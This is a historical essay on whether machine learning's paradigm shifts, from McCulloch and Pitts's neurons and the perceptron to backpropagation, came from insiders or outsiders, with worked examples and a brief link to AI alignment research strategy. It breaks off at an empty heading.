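# Whether machine learning's paradigm shifts came from insiders or outsiders, and what that suggests for AI alignment

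## What counts as a paradigm shift, an insider and an outsider

Machine learning (ML) is the study of programs that improve at a task by fitting themselves to data instead of following hand-written rules. Chatbots, translation software and face recognition all come from it. Its researchers have changed their basic approach several times, a history that Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, describes as "paradigm after paradigm". Mitchell, who helped to organise the field's first workshop, begins in the 1950s with simple artificial nerve cells. In the 1970s, programs that learned symbolic descriptions replaced them. One learned that an arch is two blocks that do not touch and that together hold up a roof. Neural networks, which are functions built from many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, became popular again in the 1980s, lost ground to methods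 from probability and statistics, and returned strongly after 2012. Mitchell adds that many of these ideas came to ML from other fields.

Whether machine learning's new ideas came from insiders or outsiders has some practical importance for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some people who work on alignment think that it lacks basic concepts, and that more experiments of the present kind will not supply them. If they are right, the choice between looking for those concepts among ML experts or elsewhere affects whom to hire, fund and persuade. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues for looking elsewhere. Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls that ML researchers once expected to specify an AI's goals through a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. The idea of giving an AI an instruction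 in English made little sense to them, though users now do it every day. He concludes that progress comes from building a rival set of concepts until it can replace the dominant set, and that alignment researchers lost time translating their ideas into ML's terms. He says one of his own papers made this mistake, and he grants that ML researchers are good at forcing others to be precise.

Ngo generalises from a single recent episode. His claim is also about concepts, and someone with an orthodox ML career can hold unorthodox ones. ML's history offers a longer record for checking the claim, but the terms need to be defined first.

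### Kuhn's paradigms and his remark about newcomers

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave "paradigm" this sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which defined paradigms as recognised achievements that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes his account of science as one of stable growth broken up by revolutions. A paradigm settles which experiments seem worth doing. In Kuhn's example from optics, eighteenth-century physicists learned from Newton that light consists of particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had no reason to look for. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn admitted he had used the word in two senses: for everything a scientific community shares, and for the particular solved problems its members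 copy when they tackle new ones.

ML fits this picture imperfectly. Kuhn wrote about the natural sciences, and in describing how research communities form, he set apart technology, medicine and law because an outside need keeps them going. He also thought that after a revolution the profession ignores those who cling to the old view, whereas neural networks lost their place in ML and then regained it. A looser definition suits ML better, in which a paradigm shift is a change in what a field's researchers take as their standard problems, methods and measures of success. Such a change can be local. Kuhn pointed out that X-rays upset the physicists who worked on radiation, while astronomers could accept them as one more fact.

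Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change", a remark that writers on outsiders often repeat. He reasoned that such people have little past practice to commit them to the old rules, so they can more easily see that the rules no longer work.

The remark is weaker evidence for outsiders than it looks. In a footnote to it, Kuhn calls the point about youth a cliché, says that lists of great contributions confirm it only impressionistically, and asks for systematic study. Being "very young" is also different from being "very new to the field". A twenty-five-year-old doctoral student in a leading ML laboratory is very young but, by training, employer and publications, as much an insider as someone that age can be. In the same passage, Kuhn says the new idea comes to someone "deeply immersed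 in crisis", which suggests a newcomer who already knows the field's troubles well. Kuhn himself fits this description. He was close to finishing a doctorate in theoretical physics when he turned to the history of science, and he then taught that subject for almost a decade without having studied it systematically.

### Insider and outsider

Some definitions of "outsider" are much broader than others. *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress about scientific breakthroughs, counts as outsiders people from another discipline, people outside established institutions, and people too early in their careers to belong to a discipline's senior establishment. The last group includes nearly every doctoral student, and doctoral students do much of the work in any laboratory science, so under this definition it is very hard to find a breakthrough without an outsider.

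A narrower pair of definitions ignores age. An insider is someone who, at the time of the work, was trained, employed and publishing in the field it changed. An outsider is someone who at that time belonged to another field by training, employment or publication. Kuhn used similar tests for membership of a scientific community (highest degree, professional societies, journals read) and found them sufficient for large groups such as physicists or chemists. For small specialties, he thought historians would need finer evidence, such as who attended which conferences and who cited whom. He also expected the ablest scientists to belong to several communities at once.

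Tests based on training, employment and publication can disagree about whether someone was an insider. Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, is an example. In the late 1970s he wrote ID3, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree sorts an example into a category by asking about one feature after another, much as a doctor might ask about fever, then cough, then travel. Quinlan's training was mixed, since his doctoral supervisor was a psychologist. His employment places him in computer science, but he presented ID3 at ML's first workshop, so publication places him in ML. The tests also disagree in many of the larger cases.

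Five questions make such differences clear, and they apply to every case from 1943 to the present. Quinlan's answers show how the questions work.

- What was the person's training? Quinlan took his doctorate under the psychologist Earl Hunt.
- What was the person's research community at the time? He was on sabbatical at Stanford University, sitting in on a course about learning by Donald Michie, an AI researcher. Michie had challenged the class to predict wins in a simple chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight.
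- Which discipline did the core idea come from? It came from psychology. Hunt's work had involved decision trees, and Quinlan had kept them at the back of his mind for some fifteen years.
- Who made the idea work, and who spread it? Quinlan did much of both. His first program was right about 95 per cent of the time on the endgame, and he brought it to 100 per cent the next year. By 2010, in Mitchell's estimate, decision trees were among the most widely used methods in commercial ML.
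- How did the field's leaders receive it? Warmly. Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, who attended the workshop as a student and later became a prominent ML researcher, both remember Quinlan's talk as the most interesting one there.

So a man most people would now call an insider brought in an idea from outside. Recording only his career, or only the origin of the idea, would leave out one of these facts.

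Most of these answers rest on what Quinlan, Mitchell and Dietterich recalled decades later. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog warn in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a survey of more than forty works on ML's history, that practitioners' own accounts give too much attention to events the author took part in, and rely on anecdote and subjective interpretation. Mitchell, for example, co-organised the workshop he describes. Such recollections are good enough evidence of what someone was trained in or where an idea came from, but weaker evidence of who deserves the credit.

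### A field and a date

Whether a researcher is an insider depends on the field. In 1984, Leslie Valiant published a theory of how many examples a program needs in order to learn reliably, given how complex the candidate rules are and how much error and risk of failure the user will accept. Mitchell credits this work with making a theory of learning possible, and describes Valiant as very much a researcher in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Valiant was an insider in computer science, but he came from a neighboring field to ML, which had held only a few small meetings by then.

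The date matters just as much, because AI and machine learning did not always exist as fields. The field of artificial intelligence was named and founded in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The earliest work on artificial neurons dates from 1943, so the researchers who did it can only be insiders or outsiders to the fields that existed then. The phrase "machine learning" also appeared in the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM used it for a program that learned checkers by playing against itself, but no community of that name formed for more than twenty years.

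The community began to form in 1980, with the workshop at Carnegie Mellon University where Quinlan spoke. Dietterich remembers about thirty people in the room and "probably thirty completely different talks". The journal *Machine Learning* followed in 1986. In its founding editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) explained that existing AI and cognitive science journals had published fewer papers on learning than the field's level of activity would suggest.

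Langley also described the new field as sharing AI's preference for symbolic over numeric representations, and as much closer to AI and cognitive science than to pattern recognition, the engineering discipline that taught machines to classify images and signals. He said that numeric methods were welcome and that the field's centre might move. Even so, a person who trained neural networks in 1986 worked near the edge of the field that called itself machine learning. Those researchers soon had their own meeting, the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, held in Denver in 1987. That conference, now NeurIPS, has become one of the main ones in ML, so its early speakers now look like insiders, although the field's centre was elsewhere at the time.

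Kuhn met the same difficulty in older sciences. Other historians corrected him for writing as though subjects such as heat or electricity each had their own community. There was no physics community until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged to form one. Today's ML came out of a similar merger of neural networks, statistics and the symbolic learning that Langley described, so where its borders lay in earlier decades depends partly on who is writing the history. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog observe that ML researchers, by choosing which past people and ideas to claim, have kept a strong tie to AI and a weaker one to pattern recognition. If they had chosen differently, some of the best-known outsiders would count as founders.

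### Units, weights and learning by descent

Judging where an idea came from requires understanding the idea, and most ideas in machine learning's history concern a few basic parts. The smallest is the unit, a loose imitation of a nerve cell. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the results, usually along with an adjustable constant. It then applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to this sum, and the result is the unit's activation.

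A unit with weights 2 and −1 and no constant, given inputs of 3 and 4, computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so the activation is 0. The earliest artificial neurons used a threshold instead, putting out 1 if the sum was large enough and 0 otherwise. A neural network is made of many units, with the activations of some serving as inputs to others. What the network computes depends on its weights, and training it means finding good values for them.

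That search needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A simple choice is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the output and the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating how it would change if each weight rose slightly, then moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

A model with a single weight w shows the whole procedure. Its output is w × x, and its one training example has input x = 2 and correct answer 6, so the right weight is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 2 − 6 = −4, and the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, is 2 × error × x = −16. Raising w from 1 to 1.01 confirms this, because the loss falls to about 15.84, a drop of about 16 times the change in w.

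The negative slope means that a larger weight will reduce the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

| Steps taken | Weight | Output | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
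| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3. This only works if the learning rate is small enough. At 0.3, the first step would move the weight from 1 past the target to 5.8, further away than it started, and raise the loss from 16 to about 31.

Real networks apply the same rule to every weight at once, and current ones can have billions of weights or more. Two difficulties arise in these networks, and both shaped the field's history. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights. In a network with several layers, an early weight affects the loss only through the units that come after it, so the slope for that weight takes a lot of work to compute.

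Gradient descent itself is much older than ML. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described it in 1847, with the equations of astronomy in mind.

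## The founding of artificial intelligence, 1943 to 1969

The artificial neuron, like the gradient descent used to adjust its weights, came from outside computing. It descends from a model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Artificial intelligence had no insiders yet, so the relevant questions are which older fields its founders came from and how long they took to become a community that could turn newcomers away.

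### A psychiatrist and a logician

The historian Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, describes the collaboration between McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Pitts, a mathematician. They met in 1941 at a University of Chicago seminar on mathematical biology, when Pitts was about seventeen. In a recollection reprinted in Liu (2024), *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, McCulloch says he wanted to explain nervous activity that outlasts its cause, such as pain that persists after an amputation. He suspected that closed loops of neurons kept it going, but analyzing loops took mathematics "of which I knew nothing, but Walter did". Pitts had also learned a rigorous notation from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Pitts was both very young and very new to the field, the two traits in Kuhn's remark, while McCulloch was in his forties and long established in the study of the brain.

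McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the idea that a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, so its firing can stand for a statement that is true or false. They added four simplifying assumptions. A neuron fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections, or synapses, are active together. The only delay is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The network's structure never changes.

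Suppose a neuron needs two active synapses to fire, and that neurons A and B each have one synapse on it. The neuron fires only if both A and B fired a moment earlier, so it computes "A and B". If A and B have two synapses each, it computes "A or B". If A has two ordinary synapses and B has an inhibitory one, it computes "A and not B".

McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such gates, without loops, can express any logical combination of recent events, unless the combination requires the network to fire when none of its inputs has fired. One of their examples was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it is held there longer. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. The neuron for cold fires only if that receptor was active at both of the last two steps.

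The model neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 did not learn. They knew that learning permanently changes a real nervous system, but argued that a fixed network containing loops could produce the same behaviour.

### The Dartmouth meeting

The field got its name from a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested support for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956. The project was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The table shows the backgrounds of the four proposers and of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who joined them at the meeting.

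| Person | Discipline | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | Mathematics | Assistant professor at Dartmouth |
| Marvin Minsky | Mathematics, with a doctoral thesis on neural networks | Junior Fellow in mathematics and neurology at Harvard |
| Claude Shannon | Mathematics; he developed the statistical theory of information | Bell Telephone Laboratories |
| Nathaniel Rochester | Engineering, first of radar and then of computers | Manager of information research at IBM |
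| Allen Newell | Physics, then research on organisations | RAND Corporation, a research institute |
| Herbert Simon | Political science and economics | Business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology |

In 1955, an interest in neural networks did not make a researcher an outsider to AI. Neural networks were one of the proposal's seven topics, alongside the use of language, self-improvement and creativity, and the proposers cited McCulloch and Pitts among those who had worked on them. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and Rochester had used computers to test theories about the brain.

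Newell and Simon arrived partway through the summer. According to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, they brought the meeting's only substantial running demonstration, a program called the Logic Theorist.

### What Simon brought from the study of organisations

Simon had worked for an association of city managers before taking a doctorate in political science in 1943, as IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* records. He later won the Nobel Prize in economics. The economics of his day usually described people who compare every option and pick the best, but Simon thought real people lack the time and knowledge for this. ETHW's *Herbert A. Simon* summarises his alternative, "bounded rationality", in which people look for an adequate option instead of a perfect one. He called this "satisficing".

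A program that proves theorems faces a similar difficulty. It could in principle try every possible proof in order, but the number of candidates grows far too quickly. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, instead used heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee, and modelled them on how people solve problems. For example, the program could work backwards from B, the statement it had to prove, by looking for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then trying to prove A.

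Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, got the program running on a computer there. The team tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and it found a new and better proof of one of them, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the three men tried to publish a short article with the program as co-author.

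Newell, Shaw and Simon had little interest in logic for its own sake. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), they said they had devised the program to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems. The program became an early model for symbolic AI, the approach of building intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic. Simon, a political scientist, supplied one of the central ideas of what became AI's orthodoxy, search guided by rules of thumb.

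### A psychologist's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first important papers on the perceptron, a neural network that learned from examples, in 1958, two years after the Dartmouth meeting. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first physical version, the Mark 1. Its "retina" had 400 input units in a 20 by 20 grid. Fixed connections ran from these to 512 association units, each of which took signals from at most 40 inputs. The association units were connected to 8 output units, and learning adjusted only this second set of connections.

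Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If an output unit did not fire when it should have, the rule adds each input to its weight. If the unit fired when it should not have, the rule subtracts each input from its weight. The unit's constant is treated as a weight on an input that is always 1. Unlike gradient descent, the rule does not require a slope, so it works on a threshold unit.

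A unit with two inputs that fires when its sum is above 0 can learn "or". If both weights and the constant start at 0 and the unit goes through the four possible inputs repeatedly, in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), it makes four mistakes before it gets every input right.

| Mistake | Inputs | Sum | Output | Correct output | New weights | New constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
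| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

With both weights at 1 and the constant at 0, the unit gets all four inputs right and stops changing. Rosenblatt claimed this always happens after a finite number of corrections if some setting of the weights solves the task. Minsky did not believe it at first, but Rosenblatt was right.

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the project and announced it at a press event in July 1958. In a simulation on an IBM computer, the perceptron told squares on the left of its field from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration was much weaker evidence than the headlines implied. Olazaran points out that the perceptron judged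 similarity by how much two figures overlapped in its field, so it could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size if both shapes appeared on both sides. Rosenblatt admitted this limit in print and complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

### What a single layer cannot learn

The perceptron's best-known limit is that a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the inputs (0, 0) the unit must not fire, so its constant cannot be above 0. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it must fire, so each weight plus the constant must be above 0. Adding these two conditions shows that the two weights plus twice the constant are above 0. Because the constant is zero or negative, the two weights plus the constant are also above 0. This is the sum for (1, 1), so the unit fires when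 it should not.

Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output unit fires when its sum is above 0.5. The sum is 1 when one input is active, so the output fires, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are active, so it does not. These weights are easy to choose by hand, but nobody in the 1960s had a reliable rule for learning them.

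Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They extended the XOR result to whole images. A perceptron like Rosenblatt's needs at least one association unit connected to every point on its retina to judge whether the number of active points is odd or even. It needs units that connect to more points as the retina grows to judge whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert thought perceptrons were interesting only if each association unit was connected to a small part of the image. They noted that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily.

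Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that they had treated a first step as the finished design. He added that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

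### Whether the book ended the work

Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that most neural network researchers had left the field before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. The usual account is that most left after symbolic AI researchers, above all Minsky and Papert, rejected the approach. Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) describe and question that account in *Neural Networks*.

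The limits were also already public. In a 1961 review article, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits and wrote that extra layers would help if anyone knew how to train them. Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including separating a figure from its background, which Minsky and Papert later analysed as connectedness.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had its own learning rule for single layers. The group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers, then moved to adaptive antennas and filters. Widrow dated the change to about 1965 or 1966, when, he recalled, his colleague Marcian Hoff left for the chip maker Intel. Intel was founded in 1968, so that memory cannot be quite right, but the group published on adaptive antennas in 1967, which still puts the move before the book.

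The evidence is firmer for a group at the Stanford Research Institute that had built a learning machine called Minos. The group's funding ran out around 1966. It hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and turned to building a robot. Minsky told Olazaran that the perceptron project was "really dead" by then.

Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971. He had lacked money for some years and never won support on the scale that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could provide. An official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions.

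So the book did not drive researchers out of the field, though Minsky's earlier criticism may have helped to. He had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks they had already done damage by the mid-1960s. The book mainly affected what people believed afterwards. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that the official version of the dispute, in which the critics had shown that the whole approach had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's growing institutional strength.

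Olazaran's approach to the sociology of science rules out technical superiority as an explanation for how a controversy ends, but his own interviews fit poorly with that view. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute's researchers all recalled lacking a way to train more than one layer, a technical obstacle that researchers overcame only in the 1980s.

### From founders to judges

Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute group, recalled a suspicion that Minsky resented Rosenblatt as "an upstart" who was winning fame in a field that Minsky had tried and left. Rosenblatt was not an upstart by age or training. He and Minsky had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and his doctorate in psychology was no further from computing than Simon's in political science. He differed from them mainly because he arrived two years after the Dartmouth meeting with a rival approach.

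Minsky and Papert began their joint study of perceptrons in about 1963. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind it, and a wish to stop neural networks from drawing away money and effort. In 1983, Newell recalled the early 1960s as one big, chaotic gathering in which everyone who studied mechanical models of the mind attended the same conferences. He judged that researchers had split into separate camps by 1965. When Rosen's group then asked ARPA to fund its robot, approval took at least a year and a half, partly because, as Rosen put it, "we had to sell it to some of the people who didn't like perceptrons".

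## Backpropagation and the psychologists of the 1980s

The researchers who gave up on neural networks in the 1960s had no way to train more than one layer. Backpropagation later made this possible by calculating how the loss changes with every weight in a network, starting at the output and working back towards the input. Engineers, a numerical analyst and an applied mathematician had already found this calculation before the version that spread appeared in 1986. The method can still look like a contribution from psychology because two of that version's three authors, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, had degrees in the field.

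### One pass forward and one pass back

Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, unlike that of threshold units. Most of the experiments in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a sum s into an output of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is between 0 and 1. The curve's slope is the output times one minus the output.

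The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Suppose the input is 2, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, the weight from there to the output is 2, and the correct answer is 1. The units add no constants, and the output unit passes on its sum unchanged.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit's sum is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the logistic function turns this into an activation of 0.731. The output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.462. The error is 0.462, and the squared-error loss is 0.214.

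The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each quantity in turn. Each step multiplies a slope from the step before by one local factor.

| Slope of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 × error (0.462) | 0.924 |
| Second weight | 0.924 × hidden activation (0.731) | 0.676 |
| Hidden activation | 0.924 × second weight (2) | 1.848 |
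| Hidden unit's sum | 1.848 × 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) | 0.363 |
| First weight | 0.363 × input (2) | 0.727 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the first weight from 0.5 to 0.427 and the second from 2 to 1.932. A new forward pass gives an output of 1.356, which lowers the loss from 0.214 to 0.127. In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several others, and its slope is the sum of the contributions that come back through each one.

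A simpler way to find the slopes would be to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network, which takes n + 1 runs for n weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that a well-organised calculation of a function and all its slopes usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. This ratio hardly depends on the number of weights. The drawback is that the activations from the forward pass must be kept in memory for the backward pass.

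### The same equations in control theory

Around 1960, control engineers faced a similar problem when they planned the flight of a rocket or an aircraft. The craft's state (its position and speed) at each moment depends on its state and the steering a moment earlier. They wanted to know how a small change in steering at any moment would alter the result of the whole flight, such as how far the craft ended from its target.

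Their solution introduced a second quantity, the costate or adjoint, which measures how much the final cost would change if the state at a given moment changed slightly. If the next state is f(x, u), where x is the present state and u the steering, the rules are:

- The costate at the end is the slope of the cost with respect to the final state.
- The costate at any earlier moment is the next moment's costate times the slope of f with respect to x.
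- The slope of the cost with respect to the steering is the next moment's costate times the slope of f with respect to u.

The worked network fits these rules if each layer is treated as a moment in time and each weight as the steering. The state starts at 2, becomes 0.731 and ends at 1.462. The final costate is 0.924, the one before it is 0.924 × 2 = 1.848, and the slopes for the two weights are the same as before. Control theorists usually treated time as continuous, so they solved a differential equation backwards from the end of the flight, but the computation is the same. Griewank traces the equations to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and adds that Hachtel and colleagues applied them, step by step, to the design of electronic circuits in the 1960s.

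These engineers wanted a good trajectory or circuit. They had no examples to learn from and no reason to care what the intermediate values might represent.

### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, came to the calculation through the study of rounding errors. He had enrolled in the University of Helsinki's first computer science class in 1967, and he told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park one afternoon in 1970. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so every step of a long calculation adds a small rounding error. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each error would affect the final result. To find out, he needed the slope of that result with respect to every intermediate value. His master's thesis that year showed how to compute all these slopes in one backward sweep.

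Linnainmaa did not promote the sweep as a fast way to compute slopes for other purposes, and he published part of the work in English only in 1976. Griewank says it got little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Linnainmaa may not have been the first to use the technique. By Griewank's account, a researcher named Ostrowski had used it about five years earlier to model chemical processes. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose slopes took much more computation than the function itself.

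### Werbos at Harvard

Paul Werbos, by contrast, was trying to explain intelligence, as he recounted in 1993 for *Talking Nets*, James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld's oral history of neural networks. Sigmund Freud thought that when one idea leads to another that carries emotional energy, some of this energy flows back to the first, in proportion to the strength of the link between them. Werbos turned this into a rule for passing derivatives backwards through a network.

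Paul Werbos was a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, with a master's degree in mathematical physics and some training in control. When he proposed backpropagation for a course in about 1971, his teachers doubted that it would work. One of them was Larry Ho, who had written a leading textbook on control with Arthur Bryson and should have been among the people best placed to recognise the equations.

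Werbos also asked Minsky for support. He brought recordings of nerve cells firing in volleys of varying strength, which he thought justified a smooth unit. As Werbos remembered it, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a "1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who denied it. Werbos's committee later accepted that a simplified version worked but considered it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

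The political scientist Karl Deutsch rescued Werbos by offering him an application, a model of nationalism and political assimilation that Deutsch's students had failed to fit to real data. Werbos fitted it with backpropagation and received his doctorate in 1974. Nothing in the title of his thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, suggested that it was relevant to neural networks. The pattern recognition researcher Laveen Kanal borrowed a copy from Werbos in 1975 and later admitted that it soon got buried under other papers.

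Werbos was disappointed, and he was recalling events from two decades earlier. But Kanal's admission supports his account, and so does Minsky, who told Olazaran that he had known of Werbos's idea and thought it trivial and impractical. Werbos published on neural networks and the backward calculation of gradients in 1982, the year Rumelhart rediscovered the method.

### Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton

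Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, began working with another psychologist, Jay McClelland, in the late 1970s, with money from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), McClelland explains that they disagreed with the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that the mind handles language by manipulating symbols according to rules. McClelland had studied animal learning and the physiology of the senses, where responses are graded and depend on context. People, for example, recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a random string. He and Rumelhart built a network that showed similar effects, with one unit for each letter and each word.

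Hinton, who joined them, thought a network should represent a letter or word as a pattern of activity across many units, called a distributed representation, rather than with a single unit. This left the practical problem of determining what each unit would respond to.

At Cambridge, Hinton moved from physiology to philosophy to psychology, and then worked as a carpenter. He was also a research assistant for a time, recording small children's speech to test Chomsky's theory that grammar is innate. In 1972 he began a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent chemist who had turned to neural networks. Longuet-Higgins gave them up for symbolic AI at about the time Hinton arrived. Galanos (2024), who interviewed Hinton for a history of AI at Edinburgh, heard that most of Hinton's meetings with Longuet-Higgins were "shouting matches" until near the end of the doctorate.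 Hinton kept asking for another six months to make his networks work.

There were no suitable jobs in Britain, so Hinton went to San Diego as a postdoctoral researcher with Rumelhart and the psychologist Donald Norman. He later told Mitchell, in the recorded interview series *Machine Learning*, that it was liberating to be somewhere that did not treat neural networks as obvious nonsense. When Carnegie Mellon University offered him a post in computer science in 1982, he warned the head of department that he knew no computer science, and the head answered that they had people who did. Newell, the co-author of the Logic Theorist, was already there. He did not believe in neural networks, but he thought a department that large should have one person working on them.

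Rumelhart said in *Talking Nets* that the San Diego group planned to meet every day for six months and work through the literature on neural networks. He had read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* and concluded that he needed a way to train more than one layer. He began with Widrow's rule for a single layer and extended it by treating smooth units as if they were linear for small changes. McClelland's account is compatible with Rumelhart's. He remembers Hinton suggesting that they make the error an explicit quantity to minimise, and Rumelhart then working out how to send the error signal back.

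The group did not immediately see the method as its main result. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, Rumelhart had slides ready for two talks, one on backpropagation and one on another learning method, and he gave the second. When he and McClelland modelled how children learn the past tense of verbs, they designed the input features by hand so that a single layer would be enough.

### Hinton's objections

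Hinton argued against backpropagation when Rumelhart described it to him. His first objection, which came from Rosenblatt's 1962 book, was that if all the weights start out equal, every hidden unit receives the same error signal, so the units all learn the same thing. Starting with small random weights solves this problem.

He also expected gradient descent to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists elsewhere. He then tested whether a network trained with backpropagation would relearn something half forgotten much faster than it first learned it, as he expected with any good learning method. It did not, and he lost interest.

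Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units that he and Terrence Sejnowski had devised with ideas from statistical physics. He withdrew as an editor of the group's book because he saw no point in a book mainly about backpropagation. He told Mitchell that withdrawing was a mistake.

The Boltzmann machine was very slow, however, and Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve it. Its performance got worse with long training, because large weights built up and trapped the network in local minima. Sejnowski, who had tried backpropagation soon after Rumelhart showed it to him, found it about ten times faster. In some desperation, Hinton asked his students at Carnegie Mellon to program it. They refused, arguing that real neurons can send each other only bits, not graded numbers, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

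He nearly dropped the method again. He tested it by passing eight patterns through three hidden units, and he expected the units to settle into the eight codes that three on-or-off switches allow. When they did not, he concluded that the method had failed. Then he saw that the error was zero, because the network had solved the task with values between on and off.

### What the 1986 paper showed

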